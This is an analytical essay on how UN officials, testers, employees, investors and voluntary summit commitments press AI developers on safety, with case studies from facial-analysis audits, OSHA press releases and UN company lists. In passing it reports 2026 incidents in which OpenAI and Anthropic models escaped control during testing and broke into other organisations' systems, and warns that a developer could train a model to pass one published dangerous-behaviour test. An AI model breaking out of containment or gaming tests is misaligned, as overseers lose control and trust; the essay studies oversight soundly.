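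The programme on AI products that B-Tech and BSR launched on 8 July 2026 aims to produce due diligence tools for product teams and to help civil society groups take part while a design can still change. Participants wanted human rights requirements included in technical product specifications, so that engineers would have to meet them like any other requirement. They also wanted companies to treat representative training and test data as a condition of scientific validity. According to the Global Network Initiative, the organisers plan to publish a practical guide and short briefs in early 2027.

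This programme covers products that companies build by customising a foundation model, a general model often trained by someone else. A bank adapting one to answer customers' questions could use the guide directly. The guide offers much less to a developer deciding whether to train a more capable model or how to contain an agent during testing. Only 17 of the 180 people at the meeting that included the launch came from industry.

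There is no public evidence yet that B-Tech has changed how a frontier developer tests or releases a model. It would be unfair to expect any from a programme that has not published its guide. The older parts of the project have had more time to influence developers, but companies rarely disclose that they learned something in a closed meeting.

### The case for and against secrecy

The argument for keeping technical weaknesses private is very strong at first. If an institute published a way around a model's safeguards before the developer had repaired them, it would give instructions to the people it was trying to stop. Privacy also makes companies more candid. A developer that trusts testers not to publish may show them unfinished safeguards and internal records instead of only the finished product. Engineers can also start work the same day, without waiting for lawyers to agree on a public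 statement.

The UN experts' confidential period instead gives the accused a chance to correct errors before the allegations are published, and it sometimes protects the person who complained. Neither purpose requires permanent secrecy, so the deadline makes sense.

The case against secrecy gets stronger as time passes. After 60 or 90 days, the developer has had a fair chance to act, and continued silence mainly protects it from embarrassment. Customers can't avoid faults they don't know about, and rivals can't check their own products for the same flaw. Testers may also grow too close to the companies. An institute that depends on voluntary access has to consider whether a developer will withhold its next model if the institute publishes criticism.

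Secrecy also distorts the evidence about which approach works. Suppose an institute reports 40 weaknesses to a developer, which repairs 30. If the developer later describes six of the repairs and none of the 10 weaknesses it left, it will appear to outsiders to have fixed everything. The September 2025 accounts came from the companies that made the repairs, and those companies had little reason to include findings they had ignored.

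Reply rates may also understate what UN letters achieve. The database can't show whether a company quietly corrected the problem without replying, or settled a complaint before anyone wrote to Geneva. These possibilities can't count for much, however, because one could say the same of any letter, even one the company ignored.

Nobody knows how large these errors are, and they may not cancel out. Still, the difference between the repaired flaws and the unanswered letters is too large for selection alone to explain, at least for faults that are cheap to fix. For expensive measures, such as withholding a finished model on an institute's private advice, there are promises but no confirmed public case.

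Software security researchers, who have dealt with a similar problem for years, commonly tell a company about a flaw in private and set a date, often 90 days later, after which they will publish it. Some weaknesses in AI models are harder to repair than ordinary software flaws, and an attack that works on one model may work on the next, so full publication could remain dangerous for much longer. An institute could instead publish, twice a year, how many serious weaknesses it had reported to each developer and how many were still unrepaired after 90 days. These counts would be almost useless to an attacker, and developers would get credit for repairs they had not announced.

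## Public naming, and pressure through employees, investors and customers

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying an actor as having fallen short so that others will penalize it. A testing institute would be doing this if it published how many weaknesses each developer had left unrepaired. The method appeals to UN officials because they need no legal power to use it, but it depends on others to act.

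### Five conditions for naming to work

A company is likely to change its conduct after someone names it if five conditions hold:

1. The accuser identifies a specific failing by a specific company.
2. An audience that matters to the company hears of it.
3. That audience can impose a cost, for instance by resigning, selling shares or cancelling a contract.
4. The company expects this cost to exceed the cost of putting the failing right.
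5. The audience can see whether the company has put it right.

Public naming can easily fail even if each of the five conditions will probably hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, which is a simplification, all five would hold only 17% of the time. An official should usually work on the weakest condition, because raising its chance from 20% to 40% doubles the overall chance of success, while raising another from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter.

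Publicity for AI safety is easy to get, since newspapers in many countries covered Türk's letter. Türk could also point to specific failings, but he has mostly avoided naming anyone. The Nightly reported that he said in his September speech that a handful of men had "almost unlimited power over AI". He did not identify them, so an executive who reads the remark can assume he meant someone else.

The remaining conditions are harder to meet. People who use a chatbot at work may have no say in which one their employer buys. Delaying a model for several months can cost a developer more than pressure from most audiences could. Developers also do much of their safety testing in private, so the public often can't tell whether a company has fixed a fault or merely stopped discussing it. Public naming works better when outsiders can measure the failing themselves.

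### Naming companies for biased facial analysis

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, and the audit named the companies.

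That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products and also tested those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
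| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, Amazon and Kairos should have done better. Amazon could afford to fix the problem. But nobody tested their products in the first audit, so they may have started out worse than the others and improved just as much.

The study also can't show whether the companies acted out of shame or because they had learned something new. The auditors sent them the results before publishing, so engineers may have learned of a fault they had missed and fixed it for commercial reasons. In that case, a private letter might have had the same effect.

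Amazon's later history somewhat strengthens the case for public naming. The company publicly disputed the 2019 findings but later released an updated product. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, found that Amazon's and Microsoft's smallest gaps between groups were in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised both companies. *Saving Face* also warns that public audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors have tested. A frontier developer could similarly train a model to pass one published test of dangerous behaviour without addressing related behaviour.

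More recent cases provide weaker evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped automatically cropping photographs in most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff found that the cropping software favoured white faces. The case has no comparison company, and the staff's findings may have mattered more than the outside criticism. Researchers have since begun auditing AI agents, as in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). Testing whether naming makes frontier developers safer would require comparing named and unnamed developers before and after the naming, and no published study seems to have done this.

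### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that publicity changes companies' conduct comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken its rules. It required a release whenever the fine was at least $40,000 and sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's "Regulation by Shaming".

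This cutoff created something close to an experiment. A factory with a fine of $39,000 is probably much like one with a fine of $41,000, but OSHA would normally publicise only the second. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to study how publicity affected compliance at other facilities. If facilities near the publicised factories improve more than those near the unpublicised ones, the press releases are the likely reason, because the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

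Johnson found that after OSHA publicised one facility's violations, other facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Fines alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because facilities just below the cutoff paid them too. A general improvement in safety is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have reached both groups. However, OSHA records violations only where it inspects. In the *Online Appendix*, Johnson shows that recorded violations can be misleading if a press release also changes which facilities OSHA inspects. The fall in injuries eases this concern, since people can be injured whether or not an inspector visits.

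In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) separated the effect of publicity on the named firm from its effect on other firms that want to avoid the same publicity. Officials who write to AI companies usually hope to influence the company they name, but Johnson's main result concerns the other firms. A UN official who criticised OpenAI by name might therefore have more influence on a smaller developer that had not yet had a serious accident than on OpenAI.

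Neither study shows that a UN letter works. An OSHA press release describes breaches of the law, and other employers who read it know that the agency could inspect them next. Johnson's study shows that publicity adds to the effect of a fine, but not that publicity would work if the agency couldn't impose fines. Raji and Buolamwini named companies for an error rate that customers could easily check. Türk's letter neither reported breaches of the law with the threat of inspection behind it nor named companies for an error rate that customers could check. His office could test a letter as rigorously by sending it to a random half of several hundred similar companies that use AI and comparing the two halves a year later. There are too few frontier developers to run this test on them.

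### The UN panel on the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The UN has named companies before. In 2000 the Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate how the minerals trade was paying for the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 the panel published three lists (UN Panel of Experts, 2002). It recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies, and travel bans and financial restrictions on 54 people. It also listed 85 companies as violating the voluntary guidelines for multinational enterprises set by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

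Some names appeared on more than one list, and the Panel counted 157 parties in all. About three-quarters of them (119) responded, according to the Panel's final UN report of October 2003. Companies and other non-state bodies answered letters from the UN's human rights experts at roughly half that rate in 2023. The Panel's response rate was probably higher partly because it had been recommending sanctions to a body that could impose them.

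The Panel declared 61 cases "resolved". Some of these parties had changed their conduct:

- Banks closed accounts after the Panel told them that the holders had been implicated in illegal activities.
- Diamond importers stopped buying from Congolese companies that could not show that their diamonds were free of links to the conflict.
- Mineral buyers admitted that they had checked their suppliers poorly, and promised to do better.

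However, the Panel also used "resolved" for companies with only indirect links to the country, and for others it judged to have behaved acceptably all along. It did not say which companies these were, so the report does not show how many of the 61 changed anything.

RAID's *Unanswered questions* (2004), a report by a British corporate accountability organisation, found that 42 of the 85 companies on the OECD list had moved into the resolved category without published reasons. Many presented this as an exoneration, although the Panel had written that its earlier findings still stood. According to RAID, named companies had lobbied their governments and the Security Council to get off the lists. Human Rights Watch (2003) reported that several governments had pressed the Panel to remove companies or declare their cases resolved. No OECD government had investigated a listed company by then.

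A company could therefore clear its name by changing its business, by explaining itself or by getting help from its government. The war was also winding down as foreign troops withdrew, so some companies may have changed their trading partners anyway. The closed bank accounts are the most convincing result, but the banks acted on specific information and thanked the Panel for it. Their response looks more like developers fixing a flaw that an institute has reported than like a reaction to shame.

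### The database of businesses in Israeli settlements

The UN's second attempt has clearer rules. In 2016 the Human Rights Council asked the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) to list businesses involved in specified activities, such as construction and surveillance, in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory. The office tells each company about the allegations and invites it to respond before deciding whether to list it (UN Human Rights Office, 2025). It can remove a company if credible information shows that the company is no longer involved (OHCHR, *High Commissioners Report on the Database of Business Enterprises*, 2025).

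| Update | Companies added | Companies removed | Total listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 112 | – | 112 |
| June 2023 | 0 | 15 | 97 |
| September 2025 | 68 | 7 | 158 |
| September 2026 | 61 | 5 | 214 |

By September 2025 the office had removed 22 of the original 112 companies, or about 20% in five and a half years. These removals are better evidence of changed conduct than the Congo panel's "resolved" cases, because the office says it removed the companies for ending their involvement. The growth in the total does not mean that naming failed, because the office is still working through a backlog. It had about 255 of 596 submissions left to assess after the 2026 update, going by the figures in Arab News' *UN adds 61 companies to list of firms*. In 2023 it had the resources to review only the original list, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Pares Down List of Firms Doing Business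 with Israeli Settlements*.

But the database doesn't show why a company left. General Mills, the American food company, was on the first list and sold its stake in an Israeli joint venture in 2022. Campaigners claimed a victory, while the company described the sale as a business decision. Two of the five companies removed in 2026 were Spanish, according to AFP's *UN Identifies 214 Firms Linked To Israeli Settlements* (2026). Spain had banned imports from the settlements in September 2025, so those two companies may have had legal reasons to leave. Companies also routinely lose contracts and sell subsidiaries. Without a group of similar unlisted companies to compare them with, nobody knows how many of the 22 would have left anyway.

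Several large companies, including Airbnb, Booking.com, Motorola Solutions and TripAdvisor, were still on the list in 2026, more than six years after it first appeared. Any harm they suffered from being listed was apparently less than leaving would have caused.

The Council could ask for a similar register of AI developers. It might list those that had released a frontier model without publishing a human rights assessment, so each company would know what to correct to get off the list. But if the settlement database is any guide, the process would be slow, and a model could be obsolete before the office finished questioning its developer.

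### Pressure from employees

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved their compliance to avoid costly responses from workers. In its account of the study, the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. AI researchers rarely have unions, but they have considerable power because they are scarce and can easily move to a competitor.

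Employees have put pressure on AI developers before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he returned as chief executive within days. Both groups wanted a specific decision from their own employer and could see whether they had got it.

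The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 was different because it was addressed to the US government. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Many of them were managers. Besides Amodei, they included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Fortune reported. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies and their staff were lobbying Washington together, so it is hard to describe the letter as staff putting pressure on their employers. A company could also endorse it without changing anything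 it was doing.

The letter may still have helped companies coordinate. Axios reported that the signatories acknowledged no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Because the names were public, each company could see that senior people at its rivals were worried too. A UN official could not have shown them this nearly as convincingly.

There is little sign that officials prompted the employees' letter. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* noted that it came a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The organisers had probably started work before then, because they had to agree on wording and find more than a thousand signatories, but the disclosure may have persuaded more people to sign. The letter gives a technical reason for concern, which is that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI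 research.

Employees had also raised these subjects before Türk did. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, The Hill reported. In September 2025, scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the call for AI red lines, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Türk made the same request almost a year later. Before he sent his letter, an Anthropic employee had said publicly that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, according to AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*. Guterres's earlier warnings may have influenced some of these people, but officials mostly raised AI's most extreme dangers after staff had.

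A safety researcher who wants a human rights assessment before a release could now show managers Türk's letter, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. Employees could also send information to the UN's human rights experts, who accept it from anyone. However, the 2024 signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside the company. An employee bound by such an agreement would take a serious personal risk by writing to the UN experts.

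### Pressure from investors and customers

Investors have acted on a UN list before. In 2021 KLP, a large Norwegian pension fund, excluded 16 companies over their links to Israeli settlements, after the UN human rights office published its database of such companies. Alstom, the French train manufacturer, and Motorola Solutions were among those excluded. The office removed Alstom in 2025 (Larson, 2025, *UN identifies 158 firms linked to Israeli settlements*), but Motorola Solutions is still listed, although KLP had excluded both. KLP's holdings were tiny compared with the value of the companies, so its decision mattered mainly as an example to other investors. Farge (2026) observed in *UN expands list of companies linked to Israeli settlements* that the database is sensitive because boycotts and divestment could follow a listing.

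Outside shareholders have limited power over AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of those at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other shareholders have proposed resolutions on AI and human rights at both companies, but they can't pass one that the founders oppose. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money mostly from private investors, who can object without the public knowing and usually invested because they want rapid growth.

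Türk's letter came too late for the 2026 annual meetings of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which normally take place in spring. In 2027 shareholders could propose that a company publish the assessments he requested. Even if the proposal failed, the vote would show how many independent shareholders supported it, and the company would have to explain in writing why it was opposed.

Customers can leave more easily than investors can outvote a founder, but a boycott needs to be large. In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers stopped advertising on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech. Facebook made some concessions, but its revenue kept growing because it had millions of smaller advertisers.

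A business that buys access to an AI model can often switch to a competitor's within weeks, so a developer has reason to worry about losing its largest customers. But customers who want to leave over safety need a safer developer to switch to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models got out of control, so a customer who left one for another might be no safer. An official's warning about the whole industry doesn't help customers choose between developers. A published comparison of how quickly each developer reported and repaired serious incidents would help them more, and would give the best performer a reason to advertise the results.

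If a fund or a large customer cited Türk's letter as its reason for selling shares or cancelling a contract, that would be good evidence that the letter had reached someone with power over a developer. An analyst would still have to check whether the developer then changed its safety practices.

### When naming provokes defiance

A common objection is that public criticism makes its target more stubborn. A company may fear that giving in once will invite more demands, or its supporters may rally around it. Most of the research concerns governments. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton found that governments criticized publicly for abuses often improved political rights but continued or even increased violence against their opponents. This resembles the warning in *Saving Face* that a target may improve what its critics are watching and neglect the rest.

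The accuser's identity matters too. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) studied the UN process in which states review each other's human rights records, and found that states are more likely to accept recommendations from their strategic partners than from other states. For a company, the equivalent of a partner might be a large customer, a respected researcher or its home government.

Most of the companies in the UN's settlement database are Israeli, and Israel called the 2026 update part of a "smear campaign" against businesses that it said had done nothing wrong. An Israeli company that left a settlement because of the UN could lose customers and political support at home. Airbnb met similar opposition in the United States after it said in November 2018 that it would remove about 200 listings in the settlements. Hosts and guests sued, and Florida and Texas took action against the company.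 Airbnb reversed its decision the following April, before the UN had published its first list.

American AI developers are in a comparable position. The US president opposes global regulation of AI and the US government voted against Türk's second term, so a company could win favour in Washington by rejecting a demand from Türk's office, though this might harm it in Europe. A developer that depends heavily on American government contracts is therefore the most likely to defy him, while one with many European customers has more reason to cooperate. What Musk did at Twitter after Türk's 2022 letter fits this pattern, but he had planned much of it beforehand, so it is weak evidence that the letter provoked him.

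A company may publicly dispute a criticism and still change its product, as Amazon did after the facial-analysis audit. A company that expects lawsuits may deny a fault while its engineers are repairing it, so critics should retest the product before deciding that public naming has failed. They can do this only if they named a fault that outsiders can test.

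## International voluntary commitments and whether developers kept them

Türk chose the requests in his letter, so a developer that ignored them broke no promise. In a voluntary commitment, the company itself says what it will do, so anyone can compare its conduct with its promise if the promise is precise and the company publishes what it did. Since 2023, leading developers have made such commitments in Washington, Munich, Seoul, New Delhi and Paris, usually alongside their rivals.

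### Why rivals promise together

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to spend three months on extra safety tests before releasing a model. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| A releases at once | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both companies test, they keep their market positions and probably avoid an accident that would hurt them both. If only one tests, it loses customers to the other. Each company therefore does best by matching its rival, because testing when the rival tests yields 10 rather than 7, and releasing at once when the rival does yields 4 rather than 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In the race calculation described earlier, the companies faced this kind of choice only when a disaster was more likely than not.

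A's decision depends on p, the probability it assigns to B testing. Testing is worth 10p to A, and releasing at once is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), so testing is better if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will test, testing is worth 5 and releasing at once is worth 5.5, so A releases. If a joint promise raises p to 70%, testing is worth 7 and releasing at once is worth 6.1, so A tests.

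But B would want A to believe the promise even if B meant to break it, because B earns 7 by releasing at once if A tests and only 4 if A does not. B's signature alone is therefore weak evidence that B will keep the promise. A published test report or an outside evaluator working at B would be better evidence.

Checking matters even more if a company can gain a lot by breaking its promise. Suppose a company earns 12 instead of 7 by releasing while its rival tests. Releasing at once is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so greater trust doesn't help. Now suppose a company loses 5 if outsiders catch it breaking its promise, and let q be the chance that they do. If A expects B to keep its promise, A earns 10 by keeping its own and 12 − 5q by breaking it. A therefore keeps its promise only if q is above 40%, and q is close to zero if nobody checks.

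### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would:

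- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with examples;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one.

The strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Companies also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources to follow the framework, and to explain how outsiders were involved in checking it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each company set its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could keep the same promise with very different thresholds.

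According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the government added more companies to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. That brought the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of them published a framework.

| What the 20 companies had published | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 11 | 12 |
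| Something narrower | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 7 | 6 |

Eleven companies, just over half, had published a framework within about a month of the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM and Samsung published narrower documents. IBM's summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's covered AI that runs on its devices.

Over the following nine months, only Nvidia joined the first group. METR still listed Inflection, Mistral, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, as having published nothing. The total was apparently still 12 in early 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks.

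### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a framework on time and still omit elements it promised to include. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of the commitment. This standard is strict because it treats a company that omitted one element the same as one that published nothing.

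The frameworks had become fuller by the summer of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But the institute thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Managers can argue that a model has not crossed a threshold if it has no number, and a company can release a model over its safety team's objections if nobody has clear authority to stop it. The timing of the updates suggests that the approaching laws did more than the Seoul promise to improve the frameworks.

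It is much harder to tell whether staff follow a framework. Outsiders can see whether a developer publishes a test report with a new model, but not how hard the testers looked for problems. The clearest failures are therefore missed deadlines. xAI said it would revise its draft framework within three months of February 2025, but didn't publish the final version until August.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety information until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The Seoul text requires companies to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations but doesn't say when. The parliamentarians therefore had a good argument that the delay went against the purpose of the commitment, but a weaker one that it violated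 the wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had frameworks in 2026 when they lost control of models during testing and the models broke into other organisations' systems. These accidents suggest that the frameworks left out an important danger or that staff overlooked it, but they don't show that staff ignored the frameworks.

A company may also keep a promise late. At Britain's first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Almost six months later, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute later tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and helped the companies find flaws. An assessment in April 2024 would therefore have recorded a broken promise,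 even though at least part of it had led to useful work by 2025.

### Answering the OECD's questions

In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The following year its members asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a trial with 20 organisations, the OECD opened the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer standard questions about practices such as identifying risks, protecting models, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

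Nineteen organisations submitted the first set of reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the first round eventually produced 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. So did Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT, and some advisory, research and educational institutions, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

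On 28 May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version, intended to attract smaller companies and businesses that use AI systems built by others. The OECD (2026) said more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it. Companies can now submit a report whenever they like, so it is difficult to say that a company that has pledged but not yet reported is late. The number of reports could also rise a great deal without revealing anything more about frontier models.

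The OECD lists companies on its website for taking part in its reporting system. It says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. When the OECD analysed the first reports, it found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, but it relied on the organisations' own accounts.

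Even unverified answers have some use. Because all the developers answer the same questions, readers can see when one describes its security in detail and another gives a single vague paragraph. The answers also put each developer's claims on record, so if a developer says it reports serious incidents promptly and journalists later uncover one that it hid, its report will be evidence against it.

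### The promises made in New Delhi

India hosted the next large summit in February 2026. On 19 February its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, whose signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The commitments were to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on subjects such as jobs, and to test AI systems in more languages and local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

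The testing promise is somewhat relevant to safety because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. But neither promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the summit as a shift from safety towards the spread of AI and economic development. In less than two years, governments at these summits went from seeking commitments to withhold a model to seeking commitments to publish statistics about its use.

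The promise about usage data was also easy for two of the signatories to make. Anthropic had already been publishing data on how people used Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users in September 2025.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough evidence on compliance concerns the eight commitments the White House obtained from companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

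The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make a model misbehave | 35% |
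| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. This commitment has two averages because the study gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. It is the weakest area by either average. The highest score is partly due to companies that had nothing to label. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and most of them received full marks. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%.

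The study measures what companies published, which is not always what they did. A company may have excellent security and say little about it to avoid helping thieves. A company may also earn credit despite gaps in its practices. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify most of the low scores, since a company that offers outsiders a reward for reporting flaws has to tell them about it.

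The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, also asked companies about the White House commitments, but its published results concern an accord on AI and elections that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) drew on progress reports that companies had three opportunities to submit. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the accord's eight commitments. The researchers did not check what companies wrote, so the figure reflects only what companies claimed.

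Whether companies answered seems to have depended partly on who asked. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Only 12 of the 27 (44%) answered the Brennan Center in the winter. Some may have felt they had already answered by then, but a senator can also call hearings and propose laws, which a research institute cannot.

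### Do promises survive a change of government?

FedScoop reported that after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they still held to the commitments they had made to Joe Biden's White House. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments, which the companies had said they would follow until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The commitments therefore still nominally apply, but the Trump administration has little reason to ask about them.

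Companies can also withdraw their commitments. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

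Anthropic (2026) said the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to strengthen what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more open. Under the new policy, it publishes a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, with reviews by outsiders. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and press reports said the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival.

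An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

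Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the payoffs. In the first version of the two-company game, an unconditional promise by A is useful if B believes it, because B then does best by testing too, and both earn 10. In the second version, B would take advantage of A's caution and earn 12 while A earned nothing. Anthropic evidently thinks its situation is closer to the second version. It may be right about its least careful rivals, but more than a thousand employees of competing companies asked in the July 2026 letter for a way to slow down together, which suggests that some other rivals would prefer to test if Anthropic did.

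A promise that depends on rivals can also fail in practice because each company may wait for evidence that the others are being careful. They may then all race, even though each would have kept its promise if another had gone first. Competition is likely to be fiercest when models are most capable, so the exception could release companies from their promise just when a pause would be most valuable.

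The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but recommended that the company reverse changes made in the new version. People also disagreed about what the old policy had meant. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant pointed out that an earlier account of such policies had relied mainly on governments eventually making them compulsory. Another replied that the same account had said developers would delay a model "if needed", and that it would be strange to read this as applying only if everyone else delayed too. An ordinary reader of the 2023 policy would probably have agreed with the second participant.

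The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pledge in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. The pledge has no exception for competition. The Seoul text does let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Anthropic can therefore claim to have followed the procedure, although its new policy is weaker than its pledge.

OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

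Frequent revisions also make it harder to check whether a developer kept a promise. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic revised its framework three times between September 2023 and the end of 2025. The company has revised it at least four more times since the February 2026 version. Many of these changes may be improvements, but a critic has to establish which version applied when the company made a decision.

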